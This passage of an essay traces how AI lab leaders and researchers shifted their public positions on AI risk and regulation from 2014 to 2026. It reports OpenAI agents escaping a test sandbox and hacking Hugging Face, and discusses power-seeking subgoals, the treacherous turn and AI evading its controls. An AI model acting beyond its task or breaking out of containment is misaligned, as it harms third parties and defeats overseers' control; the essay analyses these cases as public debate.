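Finally, Altman warned that heavy regulation could slow American companies and let China or someone else move faster. The institute replied that six months isn't long enough to catch up. That is probably right about a single six-month pause, but much less certain if governments keep extending it.

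Amodei's reasons came from the theory behind Anthropic. The company had said in March 2023 that some of the worst safety problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and that it needed to train very capable models to study them. In July he said he was "deeply concerned" that within two or three years models could do very dangerous things in science and biology, when a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) "could be life or death". Someone who expected this might have preferred to delay a pause until 2025, though Amodei didn't put it that way. He reassessed the pause letter in 2026.

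Hassabis had urged caution in an interview in January, and the letter cited the interview as evidence that the laboratories knew the risks. In October he said that people must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. The world had taken too long to coordinate on climate change, he said, and "we can't afford the same delay with AI". He was asking governments to act together, which is consistent with his old wish for one careful effort instead of a race and explains why he might see little point in a voluntary halt. But his proposal required nothing of Google DeepMind until governments agreed.

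### Presidents, prime ministers and senators

The same executives were meeting political leaders throughout these months. On 4 May Vice-President Kamala Harris received Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai at the White House. Fortune (2023) connected the meeting to public concern about AI in general, and reported that federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing law. In October President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Altman had said a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to use, but the pause letter had also asked governments to track large amounts of computing power, so the order can't be credited to him alone.

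In March 2023 the British government published plans for AI that included no new regulator. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and the government's account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new taskforce. Hogarth had written in April that a few companies were racing to create "God-like AI" without knowing how to do it safely.

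The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the three men helped to put extinction on the government's agenda. Sunak may also have been influenced by two months of headlines about the letter and Hinton, and he picked an adviser who had criticised the companies.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where I. J. Good had worked with Turing. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration set no limits on training. The governments commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

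For American legislators, the hearing itself is the best evidence of access. Blumenthal mentioned that he had talked to Altman privately, and Senator Cory Booker that he had sat down with him. Senator Richard Durbin couldn't recall companies ever pleading for regulation before. Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could issue and revoke licences, and Altman agreed with him. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. ("I love my current job," he said.)

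The senators had their own views on the agency Altman asked for. Marcus warned them about regulatory capture, and Hawley said that agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Congress never created the agency.

### Musk signs the letter and founds xAI

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter. He announced the company in July.

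Musk gave two explanations for starting xAI that year. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so it was better to take part. Altman's 2015 email to him had also started from the premise that AI development probably couldn't be stopped. That email led to OpenAI, which Musk was attacking by 2023. Musk also argued that an AI that was as curious as possible and sought the truth about the universe would be safer. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe people out because we are an interesting part of the universe.

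An AI's curiosity about people would be weak protection for them. Biologists find mice extremely interesting and still harm them in experiments. An AI that wanted to understand people could also learn a great deal from a small number of them, under conditions they wouldn't choose.

Musk had a commercial reason to want OpenAI to stop. The letter's proposed pause covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a company that had barely begun could have spent all six months catching up without violating it. But he had been calling for regulation since 2014, when he had no AI company of his own, so he probably both believed the warning and saw the commercial advantage.

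## Executives and researchers who were not persuaded

Zuckerberg and LeCun signed neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. Both had made up their minds about AI risk long before ChatGPT, and in 2014 they tried to change Musk's view of it.

### The dinner in Palo Alto

On 19 November 2014, less than four weeks after Musk compared AI to summoning a demon, Zuckerberg had him to dinner at home. LeCun, who ran Facebook's new AI laboratory, came with his colleague Rob Fergus and Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer. Metz (2018) first reported the meeting in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*.

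Garrison Lovely, a journalist who collects executives' statements on AI risk, reprints a longer account from Metz's book *Genius Makers*. The hosts told Musk that a few unrepresentative people had misled him, and that Bostrom's philosophy had nothing to do with what any laboratory was building. They said DeepMind's programs could win points at Pong or Space Invaders but were useless for anything else, and people could switch them off as easily as a car. Musk answered that AI was improving so quickly it might go from harmless to dangerous before anyone noticed.

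Facebook's researchers described the systems of 2014 correctly, but Musk was making a claim about how much warning people would get. Some evidence on that came fourteen months later, in January 2016, when LeCun said that a machine able to beat a professional at Go was unlikely to exist. Two weeks later DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion months before LeCun spoke. His mistake shows that a leading expert may not know what a rival laboratory already has, though one mistake about a board game doesn't show that superintelligence would arrive unannounced.

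Zuckerberg also had a business reason to hold the dinner. He had already refused DeepMind's demand for an ethics board, and according to the book he didn't want Musk's warnings to convince lawmakers that Facebook's AI work was dangerous. His side also couldn't tell whether Musk was posturing. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss the evening in detail with Metz, and the only guest Metz names as a source is LeCun, so the story may lean towards Facebook's view. A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask which AI researchers he could hire for Tesla's self-driving cars.

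### Overpopulation on Mars

In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told an Nvidia conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

The joke contains a serious argument about research. Nobody knows what a Martian city would look like, so a plan for relieving its crowding would probably be useless, and the planners could have spent their time on existing problems. Legg, who was very worried about AI, had made a similar point in 2011 about abstract analysis of safety. But the comparison with Mars only works if the problem is distant and arrives slowly. Mars would take generations to fill, and the settlers would see it filling. Musk argued at the dinner that people might not get that kind of warning with AI.

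Ng rejects the extinction argument but doesn't share LeCun's low opinion of language models. After he and Hinton talked in June 2023, they said publicly that they both thought AI models understand the world. Later that year Ng accused some large companies of stirring up fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors.

### Zuckerberg and Musk in public

In a 2016 interview that Lovely quotes, Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. He compared it to worrying in the 1800s that planes might one day crash. He said people built planes first and made them safe afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if they had started with safety. He added that AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors, so blocking it was probably one of the worst things anyone could do.

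Musk and Zuckerberg's quarrel became public in July 2017, soon after Musk asked the state governors for AI regulation. Answering viewers' questions in a live broadcast, Zuckerberg called warnings of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*). He said that people who argue against AI are arguing against better diagnosis of the sick, and that he didn't see how they could do that in good conscience (Los Angeles Times, 2017, *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*). Two days later Musk tweeted that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). That evening Zuckerberg published another post about the benefits of AI.

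Zuckerberg argued as if Musk wanted to end medical AI, but Musk had asked for regulation. Musk replied with an insult. The comparison with planes is the better argument. Aviation became safe because investigators studied crashes, and no committee in 1850 could have written the rules. But that method works only if investigators survive the accident, and Musk feared that they might not survive the first AI disaster. Hassabis told Metz in 2018 that he found both men's views extreme.

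### LeCun's argument and the replies to it

LeCun bases his case on three claims: intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, language models won't lead to human-level AI, and engineers can give machines safe objectives. The claims are independent, so critics need to answer each one.

In a 2019 essay, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want power because they descend from social primates whose survival depended on rank. Machines have no such history, so in their view a machine could be highly intelligent and have no interest in ruling anyone. Hinton accepts that machines lack this history but replies that control helps with almost any goal, so a machine might seek it without enjoying it.

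The first serious incidents bear on this disagreement. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes and called such incidents totally preventable. Business Today (2026) reported that the model had acted beyond the scope of its task. Both descriptions can be true if the agents pursued their assigned goal by means that nobody had approved. In that case LeCun's explanation fits Hinton's reply fairly well, because the agents would not have needed a desire for power to break into another company's systems.

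LeCun's second claim concerns the limits of language models. In 2023 he often presented the objection as a formula. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With a 1% chance of error per token, a 500-token answer would be correct only about 0.7% of the time. LeCun has also argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight and hearing than the largest language model gets from text. He concludes that machines need a "world model", a system that learns how the physical world behaves and predicts the effects of actions.

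Hinton replies that very good prediction requires understanding. Bengio's reply doesn't depend on whether Hinton is right. He argues that GPT-4 reasoned better than earlier models without any obvious new principle, and that if some ideas are still missing, people are looking for them. LeCun is one of those people. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build the world models that he says human-level AI requires, and if it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer protect anyone from the risks of more capable AI.

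The third claim would then matter most. LeCun wants machines that choose their actions by planning. The machine uses its world model to predict the states $\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_T$ that would follow from a series of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and then picks the series with the lowest total cost. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\;C(\hat s_T)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}G(\hat s_t),$$

where $C$ is lower the better it does its task, $G$ is a penalty for breaking a safety rule (a "guardrail"), and $\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. This has a real advantage over a chatbot, whose developers train it to avoid bad behaviour and then hope that the training covers every new request. LeCun's machine would check each plan against its guardrails before acting.

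But the guardrails only apply to what the machine predicts. If its world model doesn't predict that a plan will hurt someone, $G$ stays at zero and the plan passes. Somebody also has to define harm well enough to put it in a formula, and a machine that searches hard for the best-scoring plan will tend to find harmful plans that the definition left out. Hinton replies that systems much smarter than people will find ways around their rules. Bengio's worry about deliberate misuse also applies, since anyone who controls the software could set $\lambda$ to zero. LeCun's design may be safer than a language model with the same abilities, but it is also closer to the planning agent that Bostrom described in 2014.

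### Which predictions have held

Some of LeCun's predictions about language models failed quickly. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023 chatbots could answer questions about situations like this.

The formula about accumulating errors has also predicted poorly, because it assumes that a model can't correct itself. Newer systems check their work and start again when they find a mistake. In October 2026 the commentator Zvi reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, each taking about three hours of heavy computing. In late November, in *AI #196*, he credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to settle since 1859. Zvi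 is very worried about AI and is reporting second-hand, so the second claim in particular needs confirmation from mathematicians.

LeCun now says that language models do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He seems partly right to set these fields apart, since a computer can easily test a proof or a program and try again thousands of times, while a robot carrying hot soup cannot. But "predictable" is an odd word for a proof that nobody had found before.

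His claims about the physical world have held up better. In October 2025 he told a symposium in Seoul that AI was not as smart as a cat, that no robot could do what a ten-year-old does when asked, and that no car could drive itself everywhere without help. A year later he could still use the robot and the car as examples. 심, in *세계 4대 AI 석학의 충고*, also reports his forecast that language models would be obsolete within five years, which nobody can prove wrong until 2030. In March 2025 he said on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology Podcast* that just scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. That claim will be hard to refute, because laboratories have added other kinds of training and a supporter of LeCun could credit those for any success.

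### Andreessen's case against restraint

For Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the greater danger was that people would hold AI back. He made the case in June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, in an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. It makes roughly these points:

1. AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. It isn't alive and didn't evolve to fight for survival, so expecting it to want to kill people is a category error.
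2. The people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis and can't say what would prove them wrong.
3. Movements for restriction combine sincere believers with companies that profit from the rules, as Prohibition in America suited both Baptists and bootleggers.
4. AI could make almost everything people care about better, and the worst outcome is that China dominates it.

He concluded that companies should build AI as fast as they could, and that governments should not let the largest companies use regulation to shut out start-ups and open-source projects. In a manifesto that October, he added that slowing AI down would cause deaths.

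The last point deserves more attention than it usually gets from people who favour a pause, because delay does have victims. Suppose AI would save $D$ lives a year, and a one-year delay lowers the probability of extinction by $\Delta$. With $N$ people alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

$$\Delta N > D.$$

If AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year delay is worthwhile for the eight billion people now alive if it lowers the risk by more than one in 8,000. If AI would save ten million, the threshold is one in 800. So the argument from lost benefits succeeds only if the risk is tiny or a delay would hardly reduce it. Andreessen could argue for the second by pointing to China, since a pause that gives a less careful country the lead might even increase the risk. Otherwise he has to rely on his first point, which Hinton's argument about subgoals was meant to rebut.

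His second point has a longer history. At a private conference in March 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris, "This is something you have made up," and implied that no evidence could prove Harris right or wrong, according to a recording Metz obtained. That criticism is fair to make of the treacherous turn, the prediction that an AI will behave well until it is too late to stop it, but less fair to make of the claim that capable systems will pursue goals in ways their developers didn't intend. Researchers can test that claim and have seen such behaviour.

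Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups that strict rules would burden, so his question about who profits applies to him too. In August 2025 the firm became one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI regulation.

### Nadella and Huang before 2026

Nadella has never dismissed the danger outright. In February 2023 a CBS interviewer asked him whether AI might go wrong in a way that was "lights out for humanity". He said that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, and that the way to deal with it was to start with uses in which people were unquestionably in charge. In June he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He explained that the industrial revolution had reached the part of India where he grew up much later than the West,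 and that he wanted something as big that would reach everyone. On this view, delay would mostly hurt the poor. But starting with uses that people control is a plan for the first few years, and it gets harder to follow as companies give AI agents more freedom.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was more dismissive. In a November 2023 profile in *The New Yorker*, he said he had never worried about the technology. "All it's doing is processing data," he said, and compared it to a microwave oven. But engineers who understand how a neural network adjusts its weights often can't say why it gave a particular answer, so knowing how the machine works is a weak guarantee. Zuckerberg told Congress in April 2018 that many AI systems made decisions in ways that people didn't really understand. Huang did give one firm rule in 2023, that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the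 loop. He also expected machines to be able to reason within two or three years.

### Their answers to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called on the industry to slow AI progress, and Altman and Musk supported him. Huang responded on 14 September at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. The fullest account of his remarks is in Chinese, by the financial news site Wallstreetcn. He called the predictions of extinction "made up" and irresponsible, and listed earlier forecasts that he said had failed: that AI would replace radiologists within five years, that it would eliminate half of entry-level jobs within months, and that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

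Hinton made the radiology forecast in 2016, and it is a good reason to be skeptical when experts who worry about AI confidently predict dates. But the items on Huang's list concern jobs, code and products. They are evidence that people overestimate how fast AI changes the economy, and are weak evidence about whether a more capable system would stay under control.

Huang also defended recursive self-improvement, which he described as a set of sensible engineering methods. He said a company can use them internally but has to evaluate and test a product before releasing it. Such testing would protect customers from a bad product, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked while they were still in testing.

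During the event Trump phoned in and told the audience that fears about AI were "all a hoax". Accounts differ on how far Huang agreed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that he agreed it was a hoax, whereas *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) says he didn't adopt the word. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that Huang also praised Coxon's courage. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day on fears of a slowdown, so he had a strong reason to calm people. But he had been just as calm in 2023, before anyone was proposing a slowdown with much chance of success.

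The next day, at the Dreamforce conference, Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. "Run as fast as you can," he said, but take a pause if the company is out of control or the product won't be safe (Financial Express). By 18 September he had told CBS that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. The two statements were only four days apart, although Dina describes his position as hardening over several weeks. The pause he recommends depends on a company noticing that it has lost control and admitting it while its competitors keep going.

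Zuckerberg replied to Amodei on 15 September. As reported in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), he argued that each laboratory already has reasons to slow down when safety requires it, because people won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait. He supported independent evaluators, and said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power for products for people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. He was still rejecting an industry-wide slowdown on 26 September, according to *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

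The delay is good evidence that a company can act alone, if it happened for the reasons Zuckerberg gave. His market argument works best when the fault harms the customer and the customer notices, but OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them. Liability covers some of these cases, but no company can pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the most damaging disasters.

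Nadella's answer was closer to Amodei's. According to Business Today, he said that superintelligence was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control, and he called for research and a deliberate pace. He also supported both open and closed models, and did not say what would make Microsoft stop.

LeCun did not change his mind. He left Meta around the end of 2025, after twelve years there, and told Forlini the following autumn that he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. He called effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "completely deluded". De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that he worries more about regulatory capture than extinction. His company, AMI Labs, will look like a better investment if language models are a dead end, but he held that view for years while Meta was spending heavily on them, so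 it didn't originate with the company. His remark in the interview that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity weakens his case, because escapes are a reason for some concern if preventing them takes expertise that many laboratories lack.

### Who has moved

| | Likelihood of catastrophe | Timeline | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No change, close to zero | Little change, though he now grants that language models are good at code and mathematics | No change: open research and no rules that favour large companies |
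| Zuckerberg | Fear "more hysterical" than valid in 2016; no figure since | In April 2024, saw no existential risk from the next year's work; no date given for AGI | From safety after invention to delaying a model for safety |
| Nadella | "A real problem" if it happens (2023); no figure | Untroubled by fast progress in 2023; deliberate pace in 2026 | From starting with controlled uses to making control a condition of superintelligence |
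| Huang | Never worried in 2023; 0% by 2030 in 2026 | Expected reasoning within two or three years in 2023; said in 2026 that AGI had arrived | From a human in the loop whenever AI learns to tests before release and voluntary pauses |

Zuckerberg's views have changed the most, but almost entirely on how to handle AI risk. In 2016 he thought people would never have invented the plane if they had put safety first. Ten years later he delayed a product for months for safety reasons. The delay may have been due to ordinary security faults in Muse, in which case he need not have changed his view of extinction risk.

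Huang's timeline for AGI has shortened, but he hasn't become more worried. When the host at the All-In Summit asked whether AGI had arrived, he said he thought it had, and that AI was already superintelligent in narrow fields such as driving. LeCun argues that self-driving cars still can't do what a teenager learns in a few hours. They agree that people have little to fear, but Huang's reason is that very capable AI is already here and behaves like any other product, while LeCun's is partly that it hasn't been built. The arrival of human-level AI would therefore leave Huang's argument intact but force LeCun to rely on his guardrails.

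## Softer language and diverging positions, 2024 and 2025

Huang's and LeCun's statements about AI risk changed little over the years, while some of the laboratory heads who had signed the extinction statement in May 2023 moved towards them, at least in tone. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that the good from AI would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude", and Amodei had published a long essay on how AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty.

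AI leaders began to soften their language before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, although people often blame the change on the politics that followed. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, Garrison Lovely's late 2024 article in Obsolete, follows Altman's statements over nine years. In June 2015 he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. In an interview shortly before OpenAI's board removed him in November 2023, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs.

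Altman's 2023 remark is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it sounds. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% still expects people to survive, so Altman could have made the remark sincerely six months after signing the statement.

### The Paris summit

Governments changed their tone as well. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park was about safety, but France named its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Trump had already revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report on their largest models. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration, but Britain complained that it contained too little about national security, so its refusal does not suggest indifference to risk.

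Pichai's remark in Paris that the biggest risk could be missing out is easier to judge beside an older one. In April 2023 CBS asked him about the downsides of AI, and he said that at some point humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing". (The CBS voice-over took him to mean disinformation and fake images, and he may have.)

Other leaders reacted differently to the same summit. Amodei called it a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency. Pillay quotes Hassabis as saying the same month that the people leading the technology had a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much". Laboratory heads could still give warnings, although the new climate made them less welcome.

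### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Congress for the first time since asking it to license the most capable models. The hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", and Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. Tech Brew (2025) contrasted this with his support for licensing two years earlier, when the other party was in power.

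Cruz had asked a loaded question, and the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for systems approaching AGI, so he could have told Cruz that he opposed prior approval for everything else, but he didn't make that distinction. He also wrote in his submitted statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so by his own forecast the systems he had once wanted the government to license were less than four years away.

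He explained his answer to Cruz by saying that a company needs computing power, algorithms and data to build the best models. If American rules restricted any of these, he said, people would use a better product from somewhere else. This is a reasonable argument against rules that handicap every American developer, but it doesn't address whether a company should be free to release a model that fails a safety test, which was the point of the licence he had proposed.

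Altman was also less keen on standards than the other witnesses. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The heads of the chip company AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave said yes, as did Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a "notable shift in posture" for some of the industry's leaders.

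But Altman agreed that regulation should depend on how risky a use of AI is. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no, and came closest to explaining why his position had changed. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143* quotes him as saying that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He was describing what he had learned about governments, and didn't claim to have learned that powerful AI was safer than he had thought.

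By then Altman's old licensing proposal had few supporters in the room. Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style approval. Smith agreed with Altman that such requirements were dangerous, although Microsoft had also supported licensing in 2023. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster, asked what had changed. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Wildeford and includes the guess that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

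Two written answers from OpenAI fit that guess. When a senator asked whether the company maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under Biden, it replied only that it continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent development. When asked about similar commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, it said it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. Someone who didn't want to praise Biden's policies in front of Trump's party might well have answered like this, but cautious lawyers often write this way too.

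### What The Gentle Singularity leaves out

A month after the hearing, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He described AI that helps build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected robots to build other robots and data centres to help build other data centres.

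These are largely the premises of I. J. Good's argument, which had helped to alarm Altman in 2015. Ten years later he drew a calmer conclusion from them, that the change would feel "impressive but manageable" to those living through it, because wonders soon become routine and people can adapt to almost anything.

The pace Altman imagines in the essay makes it hard to take for granted that people will adapt. He describes doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. If research took a month instead of a decade, it would be 120 times faster, and a danger that would once have taken three years to develop, with warnings along the way, would develop in about nine days. In practice, factories, experiments and customers would slow things down. But people adapted to earlier technologies over decades, so their success is weak evidence that they could adapt in days.

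Altman does include safety in his suggested path. The first of its two steps is to solve alignment, so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what we collectively want over the long term. Companies would make superintelligence cheap and widely available only after that. Taken literally, the guarantee is a very demanding standard. But he doesn't say what OpenAI should do if it can build a superintelligence before anyone can give that guarantee, which is the situation that frightens Bengio and Hinton.

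His example of misaligned AI is a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term interest. In 2015 his example was a machine that wipes people out because it needs their resources for something else. Both systems have the same technical fault of pursuing the wrong objective very well, but people can avoid the feed's harm by putting down their phones.

He concedes that "some things will go really wrong" and expects society to learn from them. Zuckerberg had said much the same about aeroplanes in 2016. The argument is good for mistakes that people survive, but the essay doesn't discuss mistakes they might not survive, and the words "extinction" and "loss of control" do not appear in it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, had already raised the natural objection in Pillay's article. She found it odd that some leaders think AI will be brilliant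 enough to solve the world's problems in ways nobody thought of, but not brilliant enough to escape its controls.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, treated the essay as a serious attempt to inform and persuade. Zvi's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* was more hostile and accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. Leaving a danger out of an essay meant to calm people doesn't show that the author has stopped believing in it. Four months later Altman confirmed that he hadn't changed his ranking of the threat.

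### Amodei's hopes and warnings

Amodei explained his own change of tone more openly. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, began by denying that he was a "doomer". He focused on risks, he wrote, because they were the only thing standing between people and a fundamentally positive future. He gave four reasons for having said so little about that future:

- Markets would bring many of AI's benefits anyway, but work on the risks could greatly change how likely they were.
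- AI companies that praise AI sound like propagandists.
- He disliked leaders who talk like prophets taking their people to salvation.
- Talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes the whole subject seem unreal.

He wrote about the benefits despite this because he thought people needed something to fight for. Fear was one motivator, he wrote, but "we need hope as well".

This essay doesn't show how dangerous Amodei thinks AI is, because it assumes everything goes right and describes the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. At one point he notes that an aligned AI wouldn't break laws or harm people to get results, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

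In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and he imagined millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. But he rejected the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days, because cells grow at a fixed rate, experiments often have to happen one after another, and some data doesn't exist yet. These limits are a fair objection to the most sudden versions of Good's intelligence explosion, but they offer less protection against an AI that breaks into computers, since hacking doesn't depend on how fast cells grow.

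Amodei's second reason implies that readers should be a little suspicious of the essay, since he runs an AI company and was praising AI. Lovely thought Amodei was the most worried of these leaders apart from Musk, and found it notable that even he was changing his public emphasis.

Dario Amodei soon returned to stressing the risks. In his April 2025 essay "The Urgency of Interpretability", he warned that developers still couldn't explain why their models behaved as they did. He wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to work like a medical scan that reliably finds most problems. He set 2027 as Anthropic's target but feared that very powerful systems might arrive first. Such a scan, if it worked, would weaken Bostrom's claim that good behaviour in a test proves little.

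In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. This may be the jobs forecast that Huang later listed as a failure, though the period it covers doesn't end until 2030. In June Amodei argued in the *New York Times* against a proposal by Republicans in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years. In September he gave his 25% estimate, the top of his 2023 range. The following month David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

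This record fits his own explanation fairly well, because he wrote one long essay about hope and then returned to the risks. It doesn't fit the idea that he grew less worried or gave up warning people under Trump.

### Sutskever leaves OpenAI and reconsiders secrecy

Sutskever rarely gave interviews in these years, so his actions are the main evidence of his views. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by him and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control a superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured, and said in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

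That November, Sutskever and three other directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Three days after the removal, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it, and Altman soon returned.

Sutskever's own account of Altman's removal is mostly about Altman's character, although many people told it as a story about safety. In a 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been considering the removal for at least a year. His memo to the other directors accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. But if Sutskever thought OpenAI was going to build a superintelligence, the honesty of the person in charge was also a safety question, as it had been for Amodei in 2020.

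Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike resigned too and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved their Superalignment team less than a year into its four-year project. In June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an approach Altman had warned the Senate against in 2023. The plan was meant to keep customers and competitors from rushing the work.

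In November 2025 Sutskever moved towards Altman's side of that argument. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually. He said that very powerful AI is hard to imagine, so people have to see it. He expected that once AI began to feel powerful, companies would become much more careful about safety and governments would want to act.

Sutskever had changed his mind about what persuades people, which is a separate question from how dangerous the machines are. He may be right, since ChatGPT did more to alarm Bengio than Russell's book had. But gradual release also gives competitors something to chase, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion without a product, had a commercial reason to favor releasing one. He didn't say he had definitely abandoned the original plan.

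His timeline had become longer. In the same interview, he expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, and said researchers needed both new ideas and bigger computers. In his 2017 memo, his optimistic date for AGI had been between 2023 and 2025. Despite the longer timeline, he still devoted his company to making powerful AI safe.

### Musk's estimate and Suleyman's superintelligence

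In February 2025 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that there was a 20% chance of AI annihilating humanity. Pillay reports that in the same conversation Musk predicted an AI smarter than all humans combined by around 2029 or 2030. The next month he put the chance of annihilation at 10% to 20%, as he had the year before, so his estimate did not clearly change.

Musk's estimate counts against the theory that leaders softened their language to please Trump, because he gave one of the most alarming figures of any lab head while working for Trump's administration. But the estimate seems to have had little effect on what he built. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, he said he thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

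In *The Coming Wave*, published in September 2023, Mustafa Suleyman argued that AI and synthetic biology would become cheap enough for almost anyone to misuse, and that states might not be able to contain them. He thought the debate over when a singularity would arrive distracted from these nearer dangers. He joined Microsoft six months after the book was published.

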